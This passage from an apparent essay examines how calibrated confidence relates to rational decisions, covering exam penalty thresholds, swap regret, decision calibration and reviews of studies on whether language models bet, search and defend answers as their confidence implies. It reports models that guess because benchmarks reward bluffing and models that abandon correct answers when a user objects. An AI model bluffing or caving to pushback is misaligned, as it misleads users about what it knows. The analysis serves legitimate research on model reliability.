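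This combines the two readings. One kind of judgement always leads to action, while another ought to but may not. It is doubtful whether people's judgements divide in this way. Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Weakness of the Will" (1979) describes a man called Sam who is drinking heavily. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says that he doesn't think so. He thinks it would be best to abstain, but he goes on drinking. Davidson has to say that Sam has judged drinking to be better without realising it, and the only evidence for that judgement is that he drinks.

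Richard Holton's "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999) offers the main rival account. Holton thinks that philosophers since Plato have confused akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgement, with weakness of will in the everyday sense, which is giving up too easily on a resolution. A resolution is an intention formed in advance in order to hold out against temptation. Either can occur without the other. Someone who resolves to swim every morning, but persuades herself that a rest would be better today and stays in bed, is weak-willed even though she acts in line with her judgement. Someone who thinks he ought to give up meat, but has never resolved to, acts against his judgement whenever he eats it but doesn't break a resolution.

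On either account, a surprising choice is not enough to show weakness, even when we know what the person believes about the facts. A smoker may think there is a 0.5 chance that cigarettes will shorten his life, and be well calibrated about it. If he has concluded that he should stop, he acts against his judgement whenever he lights one. If he has also resolved to stop and then abandons the resolution without good reason, he is weak-willed in Holton's sense too. But if he cares more about smoking than about the years he may lose, his choice fits both his credence and his preferences.

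## What does good calibration guarantee about decisions?

We could not judge the smoker's choice without knowing how much he cared about smoking and about the years he might lose. An exam avoids this problem because it gives every outcome a score. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points and a blank scores zero, and the goal is to score as many points as possible. The credences of the person or model taking the exam then determine which questions to answer.

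### When to answer

For someone with a credence of p that their answer is right, the expected score from answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p(1 + k) − k

A blank scores 0, so answering is better exactly when p is greater than k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses one point, 75% if it loses three and 90% if it loses nine. If wrong answers lose nothing, the threshold is zero and the best strategy is to answer every question.

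Ramsey's traveller faced the same problem. Leaving a blank gives up the one point a right answer would earn, and a right answer scores 1 + k more than a wrong one. With these values, his formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/(1 + k), or k/(1 + k). If the model can instead look up the right answer but loses c points for doing so, with c below 1, the threshold for answering from memory becomes 1 − c/(1 + k). With k = 3 and a deduction of 0.2 points for searching, the model should search unless its credence is above 95%.

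An examiner can also start from the threshold. To make it worth answering only above a credence of t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that AI benchmarks state such a threshold and penalty in their instructions. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

Some choices on the wrong side of the threshold matter much more than others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues show in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) that the expected loss from such a choice is (1 + k) times the distance between the credence and the threshold. With k = 3, the threshold is 75%, so answering at 74% loses 0.04 points on average, while answering at 45% loses 1.2. Counting the choices that don't fit a model's credences would treat these two mistakes as equal.

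### Three calibrated models

Three invented models each face 100 questions with a penalty of 3. Each would get 70 right if it answered them all.

| Invented model | Confidence | Questions answered | AUROC | Brier score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | None | 0.50 | 0.2100 | 0 |
| Selective | 95% on 50, 45% on 50 | The 50 at 95% | 0.80 | 0.1475 | +40 |
| Unselective | 95% on 50, 45% on 50 | All 100 | 0.80 | 0.1475 | −20 |

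All three models are perfectly calibrated. The flat model is right to abstain on every question, since 70% is below the threshold and answering everything would score 70 − 90 = −20. The selective model answers only the 50 questions on which it has 95% confidence. On average it gets 47.5 right and 2.5 wrong, which scores 47.5 − 7.5 = 40. The unselective model scores the same 40 points on those questions but loses 60 on the other 50, where it gets 22.5 right and 27.5 wrong.

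The selective model beats the flat one because its confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers. The size of this advantage depends on the penalty. If a wrong answer lost only half a point, the threshold would be 33%, and all three models would do best to answer every question, for a score of 55 each. Discrimination improves these decisions only when some credences fall above the threshold and others below it.

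The selective and unselective models have the same confidence in the same answers and differ only in how they use that confidence. Any measure that compares confidence with correctness therefore gives them the same score.

### What calibration guarantees

An action is a best response to a forecast if it has the highest expected utility when we treat the forecast as the true probability. If an agent's forecasts are calibrated and it always chooses a best response, it does at least as well, on average, as it would under any other decision rule that depends only on the forecast. The proof is short:

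1. Group the questions by forecast, and consider the group with a forecast of q. Because the forecasts are calibrated, a share q of the answers in this group are right.
2. If the agent takes action a throughout the group, its average utility there is q × U(a, right) + (1 − q) × U(a, wrong), where U is the utility of an action given an outcome. This is exactly the expected utility that one would calculate from the forecast.
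3. A best response maximises this quantity, so no other action does better in the group. Choosing at random between actions doesn't help, because the result is an average of what the actions achieve.
4. The agent's overall utility is the average over the groups, weighted by their size. No rule that sees only the forecast can beat the best response in any group, so none can beat it overall.

Conversely, for any miscalibrated forecast, some penalty puts the threshold between the forecast and the true frequency, which makes the best response to the forecast the wrong choice. Suppose a model always gives 80% but is right only 60% of the time. A penalty of 7/3 puts the threshold at 70%, so the model's best response to its forecast is to answer. Answering loses a third of a point per question on average, so it would do better to abstain.

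Computer scientists express the guarantee in terms of swap regret, which is how much an agent could have gained in hindsight by replacing each of its actions with another, for example by abstaining wherever it had answered. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated if an agent that best responds to them has no swap regret in any decision task. That paper and *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) both credit the equivalence between calibration and no swap regret to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra's work in the 1990s.

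This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because the competing rules can use only the forecast. The flat model's score of zero is the best any such rule can achieve with its forecasts. But if the flat model gets the same questions right as the selective model, and the easy half are all about history, a rule that also used the topic could score 40. Calibration also doesn't require much knowledge of the subject. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) cites another result of Foster and Vohra's, that a forecaster can achieve calibration in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes.

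The guarantee also assumes perfect calibration, which no real model has. For our exam, we can bound the loss from imperfect calibration. If the model's best response to a forecast is mistaken, the threshold lies between the forecast and the true frequency. The distance from the frequency to the threshold is then at most the calibration error, which is the distance from the frequency to the forecast. The expected loss from the mistake is 1 + k times the distance to the threshold, so the model loses at most (1 + k) × ECE per question on average, provided that we calculate the ECE separately for each forecast value rather than in wide bins.

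The same ECE is more serious when the stakes are higher. A model that always gives 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of 0.05. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, the model should still answer every question, and it averages 0.8 points per question. If a wrong answer loses 99 points, it loses an average of four points per question, when it could have scored zero by not answering.

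Measuring calibration closely enough to use the guarantee is difficult. Bairaktari and colleagues imagine a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so that no two are alike. Each forecast then has only one outcome, and someone looking back could pick the ideal action for every one. In one of their decision tasks, this makes the forecaster appear to cause a regret of at least 1/9, however many forecasts one collects. Their solution is roughly to have the decision-maker round the forecasts before acting, which groups similar ones and makes the regret measurable.

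### Best response is a premise

The proof assumes that the agent chooses best responses, so it doesn't show that a calibrated agent will choose them. Calibration measures how well forecasts match outcomes, and it doesn't depend on what the agent chooses. A model with the same confidence levels as the selective model could answer only the questions on which it is 45% confident. It would score −60 and still be perfectly calibrated.

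An accurate weather forecast does not ensure that people carry umbrellas. Similarly, the mathematics of calibration does not imply that a language model acts on the estimates it reports. This is easier to overlook because the same model makes both the estimate and the choice.

Someone who holds the constitutive reading of belief might object that the unselective model doesn't have a credence of 45% in half of its answers. It answers as though its credence were at least 75%, so perhaps that is its credence. In that case the model is overconfident, since only 45% of those answers are right, and the calibrated figure of 45% is not what it believes. The objection attributes the exam score of −20 to the model's beliefs instead of its choices, but doesn't change the score.

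### Decision calibration

Many decisions depend on more than whether an answer is right, which is the only uncertainty considered so far. Suppose a model diagnoses skin lesions, and for one group of patients it assigns a 70% probability to a harmless mole, 29% to other harmless conditions and 1% to melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If 70% of these patients do have harmless moles, the model's confidence in its diagnosis is calibrated. But if 20% have melanoma, a doctor who relies on the 1% figure will leave many people without treatment they need.

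We could require the whole list of probabilities to be calibrated, so that among patients who receive the same list, each condition occurs as often as the list implies. But the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of conditions, and checking them all would take far too much data. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposed a less demanding standard, decision calibration, under which forecast errors matter only if they could affect a decision.

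They begin with a set of loss functions, where a loss is a utility with its sign reversed, and the decision rules that are best responses for some loss in the set. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for every such loss and every such rule with the same available actions,

average loss if outcomes followed the forecasts = average loss with the actual outcomes

The left-hand side is the average loss a hospital can calculate before it treats anyone, and the right-hand side is its actual average loss. If the two are equal for every rule in the set, the hospital knows its average loss in advance and has no reason to switch from its best response to another rule in the set. The best response for its own loss has the lowest calculated loss by definition, so it also has the lowest actual loss. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) proves a version for approximate decision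 calibration, in which the bound on swap regret grows in proportion to the error and the number of actions.

Zhao and colleagues also proved that calibrated confidence in the top answer is equivalent to decision calibration for tasks where the decision-maker either names an answer or replies "I don't know". In these tasks, a right answer loses 0, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" loses a fixed amount in between. Our exam has this form. If we rescale its points so that a right answer loses 0 and a wrong one loses 1, a blank loses 1/(1 + k), or 0.25 when k is 3. Calibrated confidence is therefore the right standard for deciding whether to answer. It isn't enough for the doctor, or for a language model whose next step depends on what would be true if its answer were wrong.

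For decisions with a limited number of actions, the paper gives a practical algorithm for correcting the forecasts. It looks for the way of dividing cases by action that puts the average forecast furthest from the average outcome, shifts the forecasts to remove that error, and repeats until no large error remains. The researchers tested it on a model that sorted images of skin lesions into seven categories with about 90% accuracy. In one example, a hospital's loss would usually have been much greater than the original forecasts implied. After correction, the predicted and actual losses almost matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a more accurate estimate of how good they would be.

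Decision calibration has the same limits as the simpler guarantee. It concerns average losses, so the hospital can't promise anything to an individual patient, and it covers only rules that depend on the forecast alone. A constant forecaster that gives every patient the overall frequency of each condition also satisfies decision calibration, just as it achieves an ECE of zero.

### Separating the parts of the Brier score

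The Brier score does penalise a forecaster that treats every case alike. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by splitting the score into three parts. We again group the answers by forecast:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (share right in group − forecast)²
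- Resolution = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (share right in group − share right overall)²
- Uncertainty = share right overall × share wrong overall

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies from group to group. Uncertainty depends only on the overall share of right answers.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simple derivation. Siegert first replaces each forecast with the share of right answers in its group, as we did when we relabelled the inflated model earlier. The resulting improvement in the Brier score is the reliability term. Siegert then compares the relabelled forecasts with a constant forecast equal to the overall share of right answers. The difference between their scores is the resolution term, and the constant forecast's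 score is the uncertainty term. Combining the three terms as in the formula gives back the original score.

| Invented model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.2100 |
| Selective and unselective | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.210 | 0.1475 |
| Inflated | 0.185 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.2650 |
| Inflated, after relabelling | 0 | 0.160 | 0.240 | 0.0800 |

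Relabelling moves the inflated model from worst to best in the table, and the whole gain comes from the reliability term. Zhu and Ebert write in a note on checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can always fix reliability in principle, but can't improve resolution. Improving resolution requires better information. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that being better informed, in a precise sense, improves resolution. It also extends the decomposition to all proper scores, meaning scores that give a forecaster no incentive to misstate its credence.

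The Brier score is also directly related to the losses from an agent's decisions. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of t, and withholding a right answer carries a loss of 1 − t. An agent with credence p in its answer then does best to answer whenever t is below p. If we don't know how serious errors will be and treat every t from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the agent's average loss is p²/2 if its answer is wrong and (1 − p)²/2 if it is right. Each is half the squared error that goes into the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average loss of an agent that chooses best responses.

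An agent with a better Brier score thus makes better decisions in general, provided it chooses best responses. The unselective model does not choose best responses, and it gets no benefit from having the same score as the selective one.

### From self-knowledge to rational action

We can now set out the full argument that a model with good self-knowledge will act rationally:

1. The model's credence that its answer is right is calibrated.
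2. The credence discriminates between right and wrong answers, well enough for some to call for a different choice from others.
3. The credence is available when the model makes the choice.
4. The choice depends on it.
5. The utilities behind the choice are the intended ones.
6. The decision rule is sound, meaning that it selects the action with the highest expected utility.

Any of the six can fail, but if all are true, the model's decisions are on average as good as any rule could produce from its credences alone, and better than if it treated every question the same way. In a weaker sense of "rational", a model with inaccurate credences, or with aims its users don't share, could still choose well by its own standards if it had a credence available, relied on it and followed a sound rule. Calibration, discrimination and the intended utilities make such a model useful to other people.

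An average often conceals poor calibration on particular kinds of case. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that report a confidence with each decision, found that one multilingual model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.045 in Portuguese overall, but 0.312 on a group of cases labelled "datetime". Estimates of ECE tend to be too high for small groups, which probably explains part of the difference. Still, anyone using the model for datetime cases should worry about the higher figure.

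A calibrated model that chooses best responses can't expect to score below zero on the exam, because it can always abstain. Wang and colleagues applied the best-response rule to the confidence that ten models stated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. At penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's average score, but all ten remained below zero because their confidence was too high.

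A well-calibrated model that discriminates poorly between its right and wrong answers must withhold many right answers to reduce its error rate. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, it would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range they found in published work on realistic factual questions, it would still have to withhold about 28%. Even a model with a good AUROC may be unable to tell which of two answers to the same question is better. In a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), a method that judged only how hard each question was, ignoring the answer, could do well on both calibration and discrimination. Such a method would still help a model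 decide which questions to attempt.

Sometimes a model's credence becomes informative only after the decision it was needed for. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked two models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. On 500 mathematics questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.500 beforehand, no better than chance, and 0.791 afterwards. The later estimate doesn't help in deciding whether to attempt the problem or hand it to another model, unless one is willing to run the attempt first. On logic puzzles, however, the same model discriminated better before solving (AUROC 0.767) than after (0.695), and its ECE rose from 0.341 before to 0.472 after.

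A model can also contain information that has little effect on what it does. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026), the probabilities of the answer tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86, even in a model with a billion parameters. The researchers still had to train the models to reply "I'm not sure" when these probabilities were low. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 4 31B abstained on 17% of the factual questions it had got wrong and 14% of those it had got right, though a weak confidence signal could produce the same result. Behaviour can also depend only partly on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a one-point rise in Gemma 27B's confidence offset a rise of only about two-thirds of a point in the threshold that the experimenters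 had set.

A model may use its credence well in pursuit of the wrong goal. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Because a wrong answer carries no penalty, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's credence. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach the models to guess. If they are right, a model that bluffs may be following the utilities of its training well, even though its users would much rather hear that it doesn't know.

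Adding a penalty in training doesn't fully solve this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty corresponds to a fixed confidence threshold. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to answer when its confidence is above 50%, which is too low for a user who needs 90%.

Finally, the decision rule may be unsound. Suppose the flat model has the right credence, relies on it and wants the highest score, but follows the rule "answer if you are more likely to be right than wrong". This rule works when the penalty is 1, but when the penalty is 3, the model answers every question with a 70% chance of being right and scores −20.

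It is often hard to tell from behaviour which premise has failed. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence and answers despite a 3-point penalty for being wrong. Its choice may not depend on its confidence at all, or it may treat the penalty as less than 2.33 points, which would bring the threshold for answering below 70%. It may also be following the 50% rule, or its real credence may be higher than the one it reported. Varying the penalty would rule out some of these explanations. A model that gives the penalty too little weight should start abstaining once the penalty is large enough, but one that follows the 50% rule never will.

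## Do models bet, search and defend answers as their confidence says they should?

A bet makes it easier to find out which premise has failed, because the experimenter can set the price and tell the model which utility function to maximise. The experimenter can then calculate the best bet for the model's confidence and compare it with the bet the model makes. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* with three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small) and four commercial ones (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They also tested whether the models defend their answers when a user objects. Their 2026 revision, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, adds the search experiment described earlier. They asked for the confidence in one conversation and the action in another, so that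 a model could not fit its action to a number it had just written.

### The best bet for a given credence

Suppose a contract costs m dollars and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone with credence p in the event values the contract at p dollars, so it is worth buying if p is greater than m. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, costs 1 − m dollars and is worth 1 − p dollars to them, so it is the better buy if p is less than m. How much to stake depends on their utility for money.

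With linear utility, every dollar counts the same. Staking s dollars on Yes buys s/m contracts, so the expected profit is

s × p/m − s = s × (p − m)/m

If p is greater than m, this grows with the stake, so the best bet is everything on Yes. If p is less than m, the best bet is everything on No.

With logarithmic utility, halving one's money is as bad as doubling it is good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad. Let f be the share of capital staked on Yes. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + f(1 − m)/m and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the bettor should maximise

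p × log(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = (p − m)/(1 − m). The same calculation for a bet on No gives a stake of (m − p)/m. Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion.

At a credence of 0.7 and a price of 0.5, the stake is 0.2/0.5, or 40% of capital. Someone with $100 stakes $40 and ends up with $140 or $60. Staking $80 would double the expected profit from $16 to $32, but the expected logarithm of capital would be lower than without a bet.

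| Credence in Yes | Price of Yes | Best bet, linear utility | Best bet, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | $100 on Yes | $40 on Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.80 | $100 on No | $12.50 on No |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | $100 on No | $6.25 on No |

The bettor in the second row should buy No, even though they think the event will probably happen. A No contract costs 20 cents and is worth 30 to this bettor, while a Yes contract costs 80 cents and is worth only 70.

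### From a coin toss to real forecasts

The researchers first tested whether the models could choose the best bet when the probability was obvious. They offered bets on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. The best bet is on the underpriced side, with a stake of $100 under linear utility and about $33 under logarithmic utility. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got all four bets exactly right. GPT-4o mini and Mistral got both linear bets right and were off by at most $21 on the logarithmic ones. Llama chose the right side each time but staked the wrong amount, and Gemma chose the wrong side twice, once staking its whole capital.

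The logarithmic prompt printed in the paper mistakenly gives a stake of $13.30 on No at a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, when the formula gives $40. The error may have confused the weaker models about how much to stake, but No is still the correct side to bet on.

The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. One question asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Every question opened after the models' training data ended and had at least 100 forecasters, whose combined probability served as the market price. The prompt told the model that the payouts matched this price but the market might be wrong. It asked the model to form its own estimate, compare it with the price and bet some of its $100.

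No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet against that side in a majority of cases. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing or betting as if every event had a 50% chance. This was true whether the researchers measured confidence with log-probabilities or verbal confidence.

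### Can a sensible bettor fail this test?

Pal and colleagues define the right side of a bet as the one with better odds than the model's confidence implies, which is correct for both utility functions. A model that backs whichever outcome it thinks is more likely will pick the wrong side whenever its credence lies between 0.5 and the price, as in the second row of the table. That model uses its credence, but its decision rule is unsound.

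If a model's credences were usually less extreme than the prices, this habit would put it on the wrong side more than half the time. That might explain why the GPT models sometimes did worse than a bettor who picked sides at random. The overall match rates can't confirm this explanation. The coin toss can't either, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

The price is also evidence. The models hadn't seen it when they gave their confidence, and a forecast by at least 100 people deserves some weight. If a model moves a share λ of the way from its own credence p to the price m, its new credence is p + λ(m − p), which differs from the price by (1 − λ)(p − m). As long as λ is less than 1, this difference has the same sign as p − m, so the better side to bet on stays the same. In the third row of the table, the bettor has moved halfway to the price, and the logarithmic stake has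 halved but is still on No. Learning from the price in this way can explain cautious bets, but not bets on the wrong side. The exception is a model that adopts the price completely, which has no reason to prefer either side even though the prompt requires a concrete bet.

Models may not update on evidence as neatly as this. In another experiment, researchers gave each model part of a patient's medical record, measured its credence that the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They also asked how likely the new measurements would be with and without diabetes, and used the answers to calculate the new credence by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence. The model's actual new credence differed from this by about 24 percentage points for Llama, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (These are root mean squares, which give extra weight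 to large differences.) Some of the difference may come from poor answers about how likely the measurements were. But for every model except GPT-4o, the new credence also predicted the diagnosis less accurately than the old one, despite drawing on more information. A model that handles evidence this badly might overshoot the price and switch sides because of an error in how it updated its credence, rather than in how it acted on it.

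More basically, the confidence measures may not capture the model's credence at all. For log-probability confidence, the researchers told the model to reply "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if not. A model with a credence of 0.7 does think the event will happen, so it might reply "T" nearly every time, and its measured confidence would be close to 1. At a price of 0.8, it should bet on No, but the researchers would count that bet as inconsistent because a confidence close to 1 favours Yes. Verbal confidence avoids this problem because the model states a probability, but the models' bets often failed to match that too.

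A small change in a model's estimate between conversations could also turn a match into a mismatch. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the estimate drifts from 0.51 to 0.49. The best linear bet changes from $100 on Yes to $100 on No, although by the first estimate the switch costs only $4 on average. As with the exam, counting mismatches gives this slip the same weight as a large error.

Still, the directions of each model's bets correlated at about 0.85 to 0.90 between the linear and logarithmic versions. Something stable was guiding the bets, perhaps a credence that the measures missed or a habit such as favouring Yes. The results show that a model's measured confidence predicts its bets poorly, but they are weaker evidence that the model bets against what it believes.

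### Searching for an answer

The search experiment used questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection. The prompt specifies neither the downside of a search nor the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model could sensibly search for every answer if it assumes the downside is small, or only occasionally if it assumes the downside is large.

Answering at a confidence near zero is much harder to justify. At a credence of 0.05, answering from memory is better only if the disadvantage of searching is greater than 95% of the difference in value between a right answer and a wrong one. Nothing in the prompt suggests such a disadvantage, and it includes an instruction to search when unsure. If the confidence figures are right, these answers are clearer mistakes than the bets.

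That condition matters because log-probabilities were by far the worst calibrated of the three confidence measures. A model might be fairly sure of an answer even when its log-probability gives a confidence near zero. One way to check is to measure how often such answers are wrong. If most are, the confidence figure contained information that the model should have used, but if many are right, the figure was misleading and the model may have been sensible to ignore it.

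### Defending an answer

In the third experiment, the model answered a question and a user then challenged the answer, for example by saying it was incorrect. The questions covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics and predicting the output of computer code. The researchers required only that the model keep its answer more often when it was more confident, not that it keep its answer at any particular rate.

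To measure this, they sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence, calculated the share of answers the model kept in each group, and took the rank correlation between confidence and this share. The correlation is +1 if the share rises from each group to the next and −1 if it falls each time.

| Model | Average score, log-probabilities | Average score, sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |
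| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested |

These scores are higher than the betting results might suggest, and some changes to the prompt raised them further. But they depend heavily on how confidence is measured. On the same general knowledge questions, Llama scored −0.89 with log-probabilities and +0.64 with sampling. The negative score means that it was more likely to give up an answer the more confident it was.

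The score also ignores how much a model's confidence affects whether it keeps an answer. A model that keeps 30% of its answers in the least confident group, and one percentage point more in each group after that, scores +1, the same as a model that goes from 5% to 95%.

A user's objection is evidence. If users are four times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, then after an objection a credence of 0.9 should fall to 0.9/(0.9 + 4 × 0.1), or about 0.69, and a credence of 0.6 should fall to 0.6/(0.6 + 4 × 0.4), or about 0.27. So it may be rational for a model to give up the less certain answer. The order of the credences doesn't change, so the researchers' requirement still makes sense if the user is equally reliable on every question. But if the model has reason to think the user knows more about some topics than others, it could rationally give up the answer it was surer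 of.

But evidence doesn't explain everything the models did. Llama kept only 45% of its right answers when the user asked it to reconsider, which is little evidence that the answer is wrong, and 42% when the user said the answer was incorrect. Gemma responded more to the strength of the objection, keeping 78% of its right answers when asked to reconsider and 57% when told the answer was incorrect.

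A good score doesn't prove that a model uses its confidence either. If a challenge makes the model start over, it will probably repeat an answer it gave in 95 of 100 samples, but will probably change its answer if its samples varied. Sampling confidence would then predict which answers the model keeps, even if it never assessed how sure it was.

This could also explain some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. Its score in the table is among the lowest, but it had the largest gap between the share of right answers it kept (61% on average) and the share of wrong ones (27%). On school mathematics it kept 79% of its right answers and none of its wrong ones, although with an accuracy of 98% it had only about 19 wrong answers. Perhaps it solved the problems again and noticed its errors. If so, it did better than it would have by following its log-probability confidence.

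### Are better-calibrated models more consistent?

Calibration doesn't guarantee best responses, but the two might still go together in practice. According to *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, they mostly don't. A model's consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with its performance on the task and only 0.17 with its calibration. The original version of the paper gives these rank correlations, where a positive number means that better models were more consistent:

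| Behaviour and confidence method | Correlation with calibration | Correlation with task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Bets, log-probabilities, linear utility | −0.46 | 0.54 |
| Bets, log-probabilities, logarithmic utility | −0.25 | 0.64 |
| Bets, verbal confidence, linear utility | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Bets, verbal confidence, logarithmic utility | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Defending answers, log-probabilities | 0.16 | 0.24 |
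| Defending answers, sampling | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Updating on evidence, log-probabilities | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Pal and colleagues find that models with better-calibrated log-probabilities bet less consistently, which surprises them but could be due to chance. With only seven models, chance would produce a rank correlation at least as strong as about 0.79 roughly 5% of the time, and all the betting correlations are weaker than that. The seven models are also not independent cases, since two are from the GPT-4o family and two from the Gemini 2.5 family. Because the events the models bet on had not yet happened, the researchers had to measure calibration and performance on a separate set of 127 questions.

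So the data show that a good calibration score can't be taken as evidence that a model will act on its confidence. They don't show that calibration is unrelated to consistency, or that it makes models less consistent. The models tested all date from 2024 or 2025, so the finding applies less directly to the newer models that other researchers have tested on equivalent choices.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from how confidence is measured, because an inaccurate measure of a model's credence can make a rational choice look inconsistent with it. When the three open models defended their answers, their average consistency score was 0.61 with sampling, the measure with the lowest average calibration error, and 0.41 with log-probabilities.

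### When choices follow the estimates

Barkan and colleagues concluded almost the opposite. The models in their experiments made approximately rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but did badly because those estimates were too high.

The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so to maximise its expected profit, a model should have accepted whenever its chance of success was above 50%. The model gave its estimate of that chance and its decision in a single reply, wrote the program if it had accepted, and received the result before the next offer. The researchers drew the tasks equally from those that every model could solve and those that none could. Accepting or declining every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

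All the models remained overconfident, with average estimates above 50% even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half of the offers, which raised its profits. It was no better than before at telling which tasks it could do, and its estimates had fallen much less than its acceptance rate.

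Working on a task did not reliably improve the estimates either. In a separate experiment on 499 software-repair tasks, ten models estimated their chance of success after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, partly because their confidence slowly rose on tasks they would eventually fail. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

To test whether the contract decisions were rational, the researchers grouped them by how much money the model had made so far. In each group, they looked for the threshold that best separated the estimates at which the model accepted from those at which it declined. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions. The researchers then worked out a utility function for each model. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally good, so if the model has w dollars and the threshold is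 p,

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

In the study, utility increased with money for every model, as expected of a rational agent, and all were averse to risk.

The first of these findings tells us very little, because the method guarantees it. The equation can be rearranged as

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

For any threshold between 0 and 1, the utility of the next dollar is thus a positive multiple of the utility of the previous one. The researchers set u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, so the first dollar has positive utility and all the others must too. The evidence for rationality therefore depends only on how well the thresholds fit.

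A good fit is also weaker evidence that a model acts on its estimates when the model accepts nearly every contract. If it accepts 95% of them, a threshold below all its estimates will predict 95% of its decisions correctly, even if the decisions have nothing to do with the estimates. The result is more informative for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined many offers.

The risk aversion has other possible explanations. A constant threshold of 0.8 would imply that each dollar is worth only a quarter as much as the one before, which would be extreme for such small sums. But the prompt told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing, and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. A model that corrects for inflated estimates might reasonably require an estimated 80% chance of success before accepting.

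The two groups disagree partly because Pal and colleagues judged each bet by the utility function they had told the model to maximise, while Barkan and colleagues inferred one from the model's decisions. A model that declines a contract when it estimates a 70% chance of success gives up an expected profit of 40 cents, although its instructions were to maximise profit. Pal and colleagues would count this as a mistake, but Barkan and colleagues could treat it as evidence of a consistent aversion to risk.

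Barkan and colleagues also had the model write its estimate immediately before its decision. Accepting is the natural continuation after "90%", and a model could learn this pattern from ordinary text. The model might also settle on a decision first and then produce a number to suit it. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* gives some reason to take this seriously, since it finds that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Barkan and colleagues acknowledge that the stated estimate may not be the one guiding the decision, but they take the close fit as evidence that it is.

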